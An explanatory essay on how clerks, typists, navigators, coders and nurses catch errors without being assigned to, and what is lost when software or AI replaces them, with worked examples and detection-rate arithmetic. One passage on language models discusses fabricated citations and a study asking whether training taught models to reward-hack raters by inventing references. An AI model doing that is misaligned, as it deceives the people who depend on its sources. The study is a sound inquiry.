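# Human review steps that caught errors without being designed to, and what is lost when AI removes them

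## What it means for a step to be an unrecognised error check

Court filings, journal articles, medical records and business accounts usually pass through several people's hands before anyone relies on them. Some of those people, such as proofreaders and auditors, are employed to find errors. Others type, sort, summarise or approve documents, and come across errors while doing so. An organisation can see what its proofreaders catch because that is their job, but it seldom knows what a typist or filing clerk catches, so it can replace the typist or clerk with software without noticing that it has removed a check. AI language models can now do much of this work. Whether documents get worse as a result depends partly on how many errors the people were stopping.

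### A brief on its way to court

For example, when a lawyer prepares a brief, the written argument filed with a court, somebody has to read it, retype parts of it, match it against something else and sign it between the first search and the filing. Most of these steps happen more than once.

A lawyer drafting a brief searches for earlier decisions and statutes, reads the promising ones, and retypes or pastes citations and quotations into the draft. *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* (2014), a note from IMLA, an association of municipal lawyers, describes a typical process in which one main author works on the brief over several days, other attorneys and the client read and change it, and sections go out by email for comment. As the draft passes between people, they lose track of which citations anyone has verified. An attorney working on one point finds a case that supports another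 and adds it to the draft, where it looks the same as the citations somebody has already checked.

Before filing, a paralegal or junior associate may go through all the citations. In Manifestly's *Legal Citation Checklist*, a software vendor's template, that person checks each one against the required style, uses a database to see whether later courts have overruled the cited case, and sends the result to a senior attorney for sign-off. IMLA's *What to Do When You Think You Are Done* recommends repeated passes over the finished text. The lawyer checks mentions of exhibits against the exhibits themselves, checks internal cross-references on the sixth pass, and sets the brief aside for a day or two before reading it a last time. U.S. Courts lists a table of authorities, an index of the cases and statutes cited, among the required parts of a federal appellate brief. Anyone who compiles that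 table by hand has to find every citation in the text and note its page.

By signing a filing in a federal trial court, an attorney certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing has no improper purpose, according to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, filing a paper or later arguing from it certifies the same things as signing it.

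A clerk at the courthouse *matches* the brief to a list of formal requirements. The Eleventh Circuit's *Briefs Checklist* (2025) covers the colour of the cover (blue for the party appealing, red for the other side), the binding and the length. Courts differ in how they handle a defective brief. New Jersey Courts' *Brief and Appendix Deficiencies in the Appellate Division* says that the clerk's office will not file one and that attorneys have ten days to correct certain faults. Under the rule that Counsel Stack reproduces, federal appellate clerks must not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. The Eighth Circuit's *Pointers on Preparing Briefs* says that the clerk screens every brief and works with counsel on corrections. These checks concern form, so a brief that passes them can still cite a case that does not exist. Under Hamilton County Courts' *Rule XIX Accuracy and Procedure*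 (2025), the clerk does not have to verify even the caption, the heading that names the parties.

### Explicit and implicit checks

The brief's route is an example of a *knowledge pipeline*, a sequence of steps by which people draft, handle, review and use a document or record. An *intermediary* is a person who handles the work between its author and its final user, such as a clerk, editor, referee or paralegal. An *explicit check* is a step whose stated purpose is to find errors, such as the paralegal's citation check. An *implicit check* is a step with another stated purpose that in practice also finds or prevents errors. Compiling the table of authorities by hand can be an implicit check, because the compiler is making an index but may notice that the brief gives the same case two different dates.

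The sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished a practice's manifest functions, which participants intend and recognise, from its latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. A rain ceremony, for example, is meant to bring rain, but it also has the latent function of bringing the group together. An implicit check is unrecognised when nobody relies on it or would consider it when deciding whether to keep the step. It need not be latent in Merton's full sense, because a supervisor may know that a certain typist catches errors.

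A proofreader's job is a clear example of an explicit check. O*NET OnLine's *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, defines the job as reading a text to detect errors and mark them for correction.

Suppose a typist working from a lawyer's corrected draft sees a damages figure of $12 million, remembers $1.2 million from four pages earlier, and asks which is right. That is an implicit check, because My Next Move's *Word Processors & Typists* limits the typist's checking to spelling, grammar, punctuation and format, and a wrong sum of money is none of these. But O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists verifying totals on forms and bills among typists' tasks, so if the same typist caught a bad total on an invoice, that would be an explicit check.

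A signature is meant to take responsibility for a document, but someone who signs without reading cannot find errors, so that signature is neither an explicit nor an unrecognised error check. An earlier version of Rule 11, quoted by FindLaw, made the signature a certificate that the signer "has read the pleading, motion, or other paper". In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a party who signs without a reasonable inquiry must face sanctions, according to U.S. Reports. The threat of a sanction may well make the drafter more careful, but then the drafter's care prevents the errors, not the act of signing. A step's presence on an organisation chart is therefore not evidence that it catches errors, even when the step is an explicit check, because people may complete it without examining the work.

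### What the intermediaries are officially for

Editors of scholarly journals decide what to publish and run the selection process. The Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* lists an editor's duties to authors, including providing clear guidelines, fair treatment, confidentiality, a working peer review system and reasonably quick decisions. An editor who rewrites a muddled sentence also has to work out what it means, and may find that it contradicts a table.

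Peer review is partly a designed error check and partly an unrecognised one. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the guidance of an international committee of medical journal editors, defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. It helps editors decide which manuscripts suit the journal, and often helps authors improve their reporting. Spotting a faulty analysis is part of a referee's official job, but a referee may also catch a problem that nobody asked about, such as when they try to borrow a cited paper for their own reading and cannot find it.

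According to O*NET OnLine, filing clerks file material by an alphabetical, numerical or other system and retrieve it on request. The inspections listed in its *Job Duties Custom List 43-4071.00* concern placement, legibility and physical condition. But a clerk has to look at a document to know where it goes, and My Career Tech's *File Clerks* includes "scan or read incoming materials" among the duties. While doing this, a clerk might notice that an invoice has the wrong customer's name.

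In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Discovery reviewers, often junior or contract lawyers, label each document by whether it is relevant and whether it is legally protected from disclosure. Lawyers judge the review by its *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and its *precision*, the share of the selected documents that are relevant. The reviewers' task does not include checking whether the accounts in the documents are consistent.

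### Drafting by machine, and references to nothing

A language model can draft an answer to a legal question, and it can label or summarise ten thousand emails if given a description of the dispute. It can also take over retyping and matching. Thomson Reuters sells a tool that verifies a brief's citations and quotations and also generates the table of authorities. An office that buys it gains an explicit check but loses the person who used to go through the brief with a list. Whether the office then catches more errors than before depends on what that person used to notice.

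The models also produce *fabricated citations*, references to cases, papers or quotations that do not exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing research. When asked for papers on a method of analysing customers, GPT-4.1 returned a perfectly formatted reference to a nonexistent paper, with four authors, a year, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the authors' names came from one real study, the opening of the title from another and the journal from a third, and the rest was invented.

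*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to ordinary statistics. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. The paper proves that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would confuse valid statements with errors. This bound is approximate and assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The model judges well when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model must have seen them in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training. References are largely similar, since a paper's subject doesn't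 determine its volume number. Widely cited works appear often enough for a model to reproduce their references, but obscure works do not.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is always more than zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake, so that answering pays only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points. (The September 2025 text gives the cost at t = 0.75 as two points, where the formula gives three. A slip like that comes to light when somebody works the number out in order to use it, which is an implicit check on a very small scale.)

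People who rate answers during training may add to the problem. A rater who does not look up an invented reference may find it as convincing as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether training has in effect taught models to exploit this, and concludes that it is possible but unproven, since a model that was simply obeying a request for sources could behave the same way.

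Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. The disagreement seems to be about whether an abstention counts as an error. In practice, search tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still garble a record while copying it into its answer. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with wrong details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in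 *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found both kinds of error in models working without web search, including some released in 2026. Wrong details are harder to catch because a search for the title will still find the paper.

Legal research used to prevent fabricated citations as a side effect. A lawyer who typed a citation had normally found the case first, so nobody needed a separate step to confirm that it existed. A draft from a model can contain a well-formed citation that no person has ever looked up, and courts have already received briefs with such citations.

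### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A proofreader's corrections can be counted from the marks on the proof, but when a typist queries a damages figure and the lawyer corrects it, the next draft doesn't show that the figure was ever wrong. Two quantities would describe how well the typist works as a check: the *detection rate*, the share of errors reaching a step that the step catches, and the *residual error*, the errors that remain after the last step. Office files don't record either one. A clean final document could mean that the typist caught the lawyer's mistakes, that the lawyer made none, or that someone later in the process caught them all.

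Even when intermediaries write down their findings, the records can be lost. ICMJE tells reviewers to destroy their copies of manuscripts. It advises journals to delete the manuscripts they reject and to keep the reviews of published papers for at least three years. Records of the errors that led to rejection are therefore the most likely to be lost.

Researchers have to infer the value of an implicit check, and they can do so in several ways. They can watch people at work and note when someone stops to query something, which also shows the conditions under which people notice errors. They can use assumed detection rates to calculate the effect of removing a step, though the result depends heavily on *independence*, the condition that one checker's missing an error makes it no more likely that another misses it. They can put *planted errors* into a document and see who reports them, have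 separate teams review the same documents and compare what each missed, or count the errors before and after each stage. Inquiries into failures sometimes show that a step was missing or skipped, but they don't cover the times when its absence did no harm. Submission records can show what happens when writing takes less effort and more weak work arrives. Researchers can also run trials in which AI replaces the checker, or in which a person stays to approve the AI's output. Trials of the second kind have to allow for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag, and for the possible loss of *verification capacity*, people's maintained ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated aid. Both problems bear on *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that would let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves.

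## Watching navigators, clerks, document coders and nurses at work

The most direct way to find out whether people catch errors while doing other work is to watch them. Researchers have watched people work on navy ships, in an accounting office, at a law firm and on hospital wards. Navigators work with bearings and charts, but like people who prepare legal briefs, they pass their work from one person to the next. The study of navigators explains most clearly how one person's task can expose another person's mistake.

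### Three lines on a chart

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, observed navigation teams on several naval ships during real operations. One navigator can usually track a ship's position alone, but when the ship enters or leaves port, the calculations become too much for one person and a team takes over. Some members sight landmarks and read off their bearings, which are directions given as compass angles. The plotter draws the bearings on a chart and marks the ship's position. The researchers took notes, recorded sound on three ships and filmed on one of those three. Hutchins also had many years of experience in ocean navigation. They found surprisingly high rates of individual error. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of these errors, so anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there had been.

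Many of the corrections came from the plotter, for a geometrical reason. A bearing places the ship somewhere on a straight line through the landmark. Two such lines cross at a point, which gives a position, but if one bearing is wrong they still cross and nothing on the chart looks odd. A third line should pass close to that point. Since readings are never perfect, the three lines normally form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it larger. If someone misreads the bearing of a lighthouse two nautical miles away by 10 degrees, the line on the chart misses the ship's true position by 2 × sin 10°, which is about a third of a nautical mile, or 640 metres. The plotter is only trying to find the ship's position, but cannot mark it without seeing that the lines fail to meet.

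Seifert and Hutchins describe the plotting procedure as "designed to detect error", so for its designers the third line is an explicit check. The plotter gets the benefit without setting out to check anything. The triangle doesn't show which of the three bearings is wrong, and it works less well when all three are wrong in the same way. If the compass is off by a constant angle, and the ship and the landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single false position.

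The bearing takers know what the plotter does with the numbers, so they could in principle catch some of these mistakes earlier, but they often don't. A bearing taker may treat a bearing as just three digits on a scale, which Seifert and Hutchins compare to reading a meter. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, which can make an error obvious that wasn't obvious from the digits alone. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving the bearing takers a display of the full 360 degrees to remind them that the number represents a direction. But they note that people who know roughly what they ought to see may let that expectation influence their reading.

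From these observations Seifert and Hutchins drew four conditions for detecting an error:

- *Access*: the person must be able to see or hear the mistake, or some sign of it.
- *Knowledge or expectation*: they must know how the process works, or have some idea of the right result, so that the mistake looks wrong to them.
- *Attention*: they must actually be attending to that part of the work and comparing it with what they expect.
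- *Perspective*: people who use the same information for different purposes notice different discrepancies.

On the ships, team members had access to each other's work because they worked within sight and earshot. Each had a separate job, but they caught many errors by following what their neighbours were doing. Attention was less dependable, because a heavy workload can lead people to make more errors and leaves them less time to watch anyone else.

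Navy novices began by taking bearings and later moved on to plotting, so whoever received a bearing had usually taken bearings before and knew how they went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins saw no sign that anyone had arranged this on purpose. If a machine took the bearings, future plotters would no longer get that experience, even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the novices.

One incident shows all of this. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice measured the distance the ship covered in an hour and marked off four of these lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster, who was watching, pointed out that the ship could not go as far as that mark and still be back in time. Suppose the ship was already an hour from harbour. It could sail west for another hour and a half,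 but then had to turn round at 13:30 to allow two and a half hours for the return. If it had continued to the novice's mark, it would have arrived there at 15:00 and reached the harbour at 19:00. The quartermaster could see the chart and knew the calculation, and probably guessed that the novice had worked out how far the ship could travel in four hours without allowing for the return.

Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the work without taking part. This explicit check has drawbacks. The team loses someone who could be doing calculations, and the evaluator may notice a mistake much later than someone involved in the calculation would. But the evaluator has time to check whether the plotted position fits what is visible outside the ship, which the rest of the team may be too busy to do.

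### A missing page in accounts payable

Office clerks can do something similar with paper. In the summer of 1979, Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, recorded conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. She examines one of them in detail in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983).

The written procedure was simple. When the company ordered goods, copies of the purchase order went to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office. The receiving department marked off the items as they arrived and sent accounting a copy of the marked order. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk matched the three papers, checked the prices, quantities, sales tax and reference numbers, and started the payment.

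The case began with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The clerk, whom Suchman calls K, could not find the original purchase order. The receiving department's copy showed that all eight items had arrived, but the file of paid invoices contained payments for items 3 and 8 only, so six items seemed to be unpaid. Yet the supplier had told K that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order. K and her supervisor agreed that there had to be another record of payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the supervisor began going through everything the company had ever paid this supplier.

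K went back to the papers she already had. The supplier had explained that a number on the overdue invoice marked it as the third for this order. K counted three invoices already, one for item 3, one for item 8, and one for items 6 and 7, so there might be no other bill to find. Later she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of a bill. It charged $156 for three units and showed $117 in tax.

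That would be a tax rate of 75%. At a plausible rate of 6%, the tax on $156 would be $9.36, and $117 would be the tax on $1,950 worth of goods. Even without knowing the exact rate, K could see that the tax had to cover other items, which the supplier must have listed on page one, now missing from the file. Two packing slips attached to the same papers supported this, as they listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5 together with item 8. The company had apparently paid for all five at once. The supervisor told K to ask the supplier for page one and to offer payment for items 6 and 7.

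It is debatable whether this was an implicit check. K's job was to audit invoices, and sales tax was on the list of things to audit, so she already had a reason to look at the figure. But the written check compares the tax with the goods to find out whether the supplier has charged correctly. K used the mismatch to discover a gap in her own company's records, which the procedure didn't require. She found it because she couldn't settle the overdue bill until the file made sense. Without page one, the office might have kept looking for a payment record that did not exist, or paid for four items twice.

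Suchman's own interest was in software design. If a designer treats office work as the execution of fixed steps and builds a system that requires consistent papers as input, Suchman argues, people have to do the interpretive work before they enter anything. An office that has cut the clerks' time because the system now "does" accounts payable may find that nobody does this interpretive work. She considered full automation impossible anyway, which was a more natural view in 1983 than it is now. A current language model could very likely infer the missing page from the same papers. Somebody would still have to give it the paid invoice, the packing slips and the supplier's remark about the numbering, and K only found out which of these mattered by working on the problem.

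K's discovery would have left as little trace as a typist's query about a damages figure. Clerks in this office often completed records after the event, which Suchman regards as normal record-keeping rather than faking. Once page one arrived and K put it in the folder, the file would look like any other purchase file.

### Coding documents at a law firm

K's supervisor knew what K was doing, but at a large law firm that Suchman later studied with two colleagues, senior people had very little idea of what some of their clerical staff did. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes how the firm prepared for big lawsuits. The firm collected paper documents from its client's files, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and junior attorneys picked out the ones it had to hand over to the other side. An office of temporary workers, many with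 bachelor's degrees, then built a database that indexed the documents. For each document, a coder recorded the type, the date and certain details of the content. Paralegals later searched the database for whatever the attorneys needed.

A senior attorney told the researchers that for the coding stage "you hire chimpanzees to type in" the sender, recipient and date. Lawyers would then read each document again "with their brain turned on". He repeated this description several times. The researchers never came across the coding during their time with the firm's attorneys, and had to ask around to find the office where it took place.

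Coders there received boxes of several hundred loose sheets and had to decide where each document began and ended. Paper clips gave at most a hint, so coders had to understand each page well enough to judge whether it belonged with the one before it. Choosing a date also took judgement. When one party had written an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to choose the date that would be most useful to an attorney searching for it. If the coder chose badly, an attorney who searched by date might never see the document and would have no way of knowing it was in the box.

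This is good evidence that a job the attorneys considered mechanical required thought, but weaker evidence that the coders caught errors. Blomberg and colleagues describe coders avoiding their own mistakes, but report no case of a coder finding somebody else's. Coders who had read thousands of pages of one client's files were well placed to notice, say, two versions of a contract with different sums, and their supervisor believed they could take over some of the junior attorneys' decisions about content. But nobody tested this. The researchers were also not neutral, since by their own account they tried to speak for the supervisor when they presented their findings to the firm.

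They did so because the firm's director of technology had told them in confidence that senior management was thinking of closing the coding office and sending the documents to the Philippines. He said the quality of the results would be "guaranteed" but did not explain how. In weighing the savings, management was overlooking most of what made the work difficult.

The coding staff kept their jobs, at least for the time being, partly by reducing their cost. Previously, one person coded each document on a paper form and a co-worker typed the form into the database. The staff began coding directly into the database, which removed the second person from the process. Someone typing from a form may notice an impossible date, but may also mistype a correct one. The paper doesn't report what happened to the error rate or give any indication that the firm measured it.

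In another part of the firm, the researchers nearly removed an intermediary themselves. An attorney they call M kept a large cabinet of model agreements that colleagues could adapt. To use it they had to ask M, who helped them judge whether any of the documents suited their transaction and explained why, for example because one protected the lender. The researchers scanned 862 of M's documents and built a program for searching them. They wondered whether the file would lose some of its value to colleagues who could use it without going through M. A junior attorney who finds a loan agreement by keyword doesn't hear from M, who might have said that it favours the wrong side. The program ran on a machine that was incompatible with the firm's other computers, so the researchers could not observe what colleagues would do without M.

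### Who intercepted prescribing errors

Hospital researchers have counted the catches. In a hospital that used paper orders, a doctor wrote a prescription, a unit secretary or nurse copied it onto a medication sheet, a pharmacist dispensed the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient. For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues followed these orders for six months in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. Study nurses visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. Interviewers then questioned everyone who knew about an incident, with doctors interviewing doctors and nurses interviewing nurses. The study found 334 errors that harmed or could have harmed a patient.

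| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors found | Errors intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) |

Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Nurses stopped 55 of the 63 intercepted doctors' errors, and pharmacists stopped the other eight.

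Much of the difference between the first row and the fourth comes from when the errors occur. Other people have to work with a doctor's order after it is written, but nobody handles a drug after a nurse has injected it. Wrong doses show the same pattern. Colleagues intercepted 35 of the 50 that arose in doctors' orders, but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug. However, the way the researchers counted errors exaggerates the difference. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded separate errors for the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, because each had had a chance to prevent it. A nurse who failed to notice a doctor's mistake could therefore appear in the fourth row as the source of a new error that nobody intercepted. About a fifth of the incidents involved errors at more than one stage.

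The secretaries who transcribed doctors' orders had the same access to them as the nurses did, and had to go through them word by word. But they had no medical training and often could not read the handwriting, and everyone in the hospital other than the nurses and pharmacists, secretaries included, made only about 2% of the interceptions. Transcription also introduced 40 errors of its own. Leape and colleagues note that having several people handle an order creates more opportunities for error as well as more chances to catch one. In the navigation study's terms, the secretaries lacked knowledge, and their task did not give them a useful perspective either, because they could copy a dose correctly without knowing whether it was safe. Nurses had to prepare that dose and give it to a patient whose condition they knew. It seems likely that removing a person who only copies information lets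 few additional errors through, fewer than removing one who has to use it.

The hospitals required nurses to inspect transcribed orders and to look for allergies before giving a drug, and the study does not separate errors caught by these official checks from those caught in the nurses' ordinary work. Official checks alone were not enough. At one of the hospitals, as many as six people might write down a patient's allergies in different parts of the record, and staff had to check for them at every stage, yet about a third of the orders for drugs to which patients were allergic got through. In some cases a doctor had ordered a drug directly below the note about the patient's allergy to it.

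The 48% figure could be too low or too high. Leape and colleagues think the real interception rate may be considerably higher, because a catch left no record if a nurse questioned a dose over the telephone and the doctor changed it before anyone wrote it down. But the researchers also missed some errors, and the staff are more likely to have missed those too. The companion paper by Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995), *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, explains that the incidents came from reports by nurses and pharmacists and from reading patients' charts, so catches by anyone else were probably less likely to be counted.

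### When doctors type the orders

Leape and colleagues concluded that hospitals should have doctors type their orders into a computer. Nobody would then have to transcribe the orders, and the system could warn of an allergy or an excessive dose before an order went out. One of the two hospitals in the study had installed such a system by the time the paper appeared.

About a decade later, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) examined how electronic ordering worked in practice at a 750-bed teaching hospital in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. They interviewed and shadowed doctors and nurses, watched pharmacists review orders, and surveyed 261 house staff, the doctors in training who entered most of the orders. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

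The hospital's pharmacists still reviewed every order and rejected about 4% of them, but the system had changed what people saw and when. It displayed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order, and house staff said this encouraged them to leave allergies to the pharmacists, although nobody had decided to move that responsibility. Only the pharmacists' computer warned of dangerous drug combinations, and they had to telephone doctors about questionable orders, which took time and caused friction.

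Antibiotics were another problem. Approval to prescribe them generally lasted three days, and on the second day staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. This made sense when doctors had the chart in front of them as they wrote orders. With electronic ordering they mostly looked at the screen, which showed no reminder, and 83% of the house staff had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics in the previous three months. In a more alarming case, a doctor ordered a drug to prevent organ rejection that was not on the hospital's standard list. The order never reached the pharmacy or appeared among the patient's medications, so the pharmacists and nurses who knew enough to catch the problem could not see the order, and the patient went without the drug for six days.

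Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004) had reported similar problems with hospital information systems and sorted them into two kinds: errors in entering or retrieving information, and errors in the communication and coordination between staff that the systems were supposed to support. The second kind would include the loss of an implicit check, such as when a nurse no longer questions an order because it no longer goes through the nurse. Koppel and colleagues point out that this earlier work was entirely qualitative and gave no frequencies.

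As soon as Koppel's study came out, supporters of electronic ordering objected that it covered a system whose first version dated from the late 1960s, at a single hospital that no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). Koppel and colleagues had partly answered this in the paper, noting that the same product had held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than its competitors. More importantly, they also conceded that their survey recorded risks doctors had noticed and did not measure harm to patients, that many of the errors had also existed on paper, and that they had not directly compared paper with electronic ordering.

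Later research mostly favours electronic systems. *Interventions to reduce the incidence of medical error and its financial burden* (2022), a summary of systematic reviews, covers 25 on electronic systems and finds that they reduce medication errors, by as much as 90% in the most favourable result for electronic ordering. But the new kinds of error persist. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) analysed 2,522 medication errors and found that orders that never reached their intended destination were among the most frequent problems, along with wrong doses and duplicate orders.

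Hospitals therefore seem to have gained more than they lost. It is harder to say what they lost, because a hospital that installs electronic ordering usually removes the person who transcribes orders and gets rid of illegible handwriting at the same time, and often adds automatic warnings. Koppel and colleagues observe that studies often evaluate the ordering system and the decision support together. Removing the transcriber could cause a real loss even when the overall improvement is large, provided that the warnings more than make up for it. An organisation that removes the person and adds no new check can't expect the same result.

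### What observers choose to watch

Few observational studies count the errors that people caught. Seifert and Hutchins wrote that they knew of no way to quantify the trade-offs they had described, such as the one between having a skilled navigator evaluate and having the same person calculate. Suchman's study follows a single bill, and she called it "suggestive rather than exhaustive". Blomberg and colleagues studied one firm, which they chose partly because legal work involves so many documents and seemed to suit the technology they were developing. They accept that this limits how far their findings apply elsewhere.

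The choice of cases probably makes implicit checks look more common than they are. K's overdue invoice gave Suchman something to analyse because the papers didn't match. Most invoices presumably do match, and clerks presumably pay the wrong amount on some of the others without noticing, but neither kind gives a researcher much to analyse. A manager deciding whether to replace K would need to know how often such puzzles came up and how many of them she solved, which can't be learned from one conversation.

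Observers can also record only the mistakes they recognise. Hutchins was an experienced navigator and could replay the recordings, so he and Seifert were better placed than most to spot errors. But their notes would not include a wrong bearing that they and the plotter all missed. The share of errors that the teams corrected could therefore be lower than "virtually all", and nobody can tell from the recordings by how much.

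## How much protection a removed check provided

Arithmetic can supply part of what observation leaves out, by estimating how many more errors would get through if one person left the pipeline.

### Multiplying the misses

A step with detection rate d lets through a share 1 − d of the errors that reach it. If a document starts with E errors, the steps miss errors independently, and nobody adds new ones, the residual error after three steps is

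E × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

and each further step adds another factor of the same form.

Suppose the briefs that a law office drafts in a year contain 1,000 errors, and three people each catch 30% of the errors that reach them. The first leaves 700, the second 490 and the third 343. With only two of them, 490 would remain, so removing one person lets through another 147. This number changes a great deal with the quality of the other two:

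| Detection rate of each of the other two steps | Errors left with the 30% step | Errors left without it | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 60% | 112 | 160 | 48 |
| 30% | 343 | 490 | 147 |
| 10% | 567 | 810 | 243 |

In every row, removing the step that catches 30% of errors raises the number of remaining errors by 43%, because that step let only 70% of them through. When the other steps are good, this means three more errors. A weak check prevents the most errors when the other checks are weak too, as they seem to be in journal peer review, where referees miss most of the errors that experimenters plant.

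Counting a person's catches doesn't measure their value either. When all three people catch 30% of the errors that reach them, the first catches 300 and the last only 147. Removing the first would let through 147 more errors, since the other two would catch 153 of those 300. The Boston hospital study has the same problem. Nurses intercepted 55 of the 130 errors in doctors' orders, and 67 got past everyone. Without the nurses, between 67 and 122 would have got through, depending on how many of the 55 somebody else would have caught.

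The formula also leaves out the errors that a step creates, as transcription did in Boston. Removing such a step can reduce errors even if the step catches some.

### Errors that everyone finds hard

In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) objected to a model that assumed a proofreader was equally likely to catch any misprint. Most readers spot "adn" more easily than an error in a long German journal title, and ordinary misprints more easily than a reference to the wrong equation.

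Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches them with probability 0.5, while the other half are hard and are caught with probability 0.1. The average is 0.3, as before. After three reviewers, 12.5% of the easy errors (0.5³) and 72.9% of the hard ones (0.9³) remain, or 42.7% of the total. The reviewers have therefore caught about 57% of the errors, whereas a uniform rate of 0.3 would give 66%. The discrepancy grows with more reviewers. After ten, the uniform rate would leave 2.8% of the errors, but 17.5% actually remain, almost all of them hard. Tierney shows that, for repeated readings, using the average rate always underestimates the remaining errors unless all errors are equally hard to find.

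The reviewers in this example never talk to each other, but their misses aren't independent. If the first reviewer misses an error, the chance that it is a hard one rises from 50% to 64%, which raises the second reviewer's chance of missing it from 70% to 76%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, adapts a general formula for this effect from work by Eckhardt and Lee. The probability that two parties both fail on an item is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across items. The covariance is positive when both parties tend to fail on the same items. Here the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the covariance is 0.04, so two reviewers both miss 53% of the errors.

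This makes the third reviewer less valuable than the simple formula suggests, because most of the errors the first two miss are hard for the third as well. Removing that reviewer lets through 103 more errors per 1,000, rather than the 147 the formula predicts. But someone who finds different things hard can be worth much more than their detection rate implies. The first two reviewers have left 125 easy errors and 405 hard ones. Suppose one clerk catches a fifth of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, and another does the reverse. Either would catch 10% of the original errors, but the first would stop 25 of the remaining errors and the second 81. A filing clerk who knows no law but recognises all the client's customers might well resemble the second. Seifert and Hutchins's observation that people with different purposes notice different discrepancies therefore matters for the arithmetic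 too.

### Estimating what nobody found

An office can't calculate a detection rate from a list of corrections, because it doesn't know the total number of errors. The mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate that total in 1976, which Futility Closet's *Best Laid Plans* (2015) explains.

Two proofreaders read the same text separately. The first finds A errors, the second finds B, and C errors appear on both lists. Let M be the unknown total, and let p and q be the readers' detection rates. Then A is about pM and B is about qM. If the readers miss errors independently, C is about pqM. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C leaves M, so the total is about AB/C. Between them the readers have found A + B − C different errors, and subtracting these from the total gives

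unseen errors ≈ (A − C)(B − C)/C

Since p and q cancel out, the estimate doesn't require knowing how good the readers are. In an example from Plus Magazine, one reader finds 32 errors and the other 23, with 16 in common. The estimated total is 32 × 23/16 = 46. Together the readers find 39, which leaves an estimated seven that both missed.

Implicit checks rarely leave the lists that this method requires, but translators' corrections sometimes do. Flying Colours Maths' *The Maths Behind The Errors In The Maths Behind* estimates how many mistakes remain in its author's popular mathematics book from those reported by the translators into Swedish and Korean. One translator had found eight mistakes and the other 15, and two of these were the same. Pólya's formula gives a total of 60 mistakes, 39 of them still unseen. The figure is rough because the overlap is so small. If the translators had found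 three mistakes in common, the estimate would be 20 unseen, and with one in common it would be 98. A reader pointed out after Pólya's article appeared that the formula divides by zero if there are none in common. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes the journal's editorial note on this, which adds that Chandra Sekar and Deming had published the same estimate in 1949 and that demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths.

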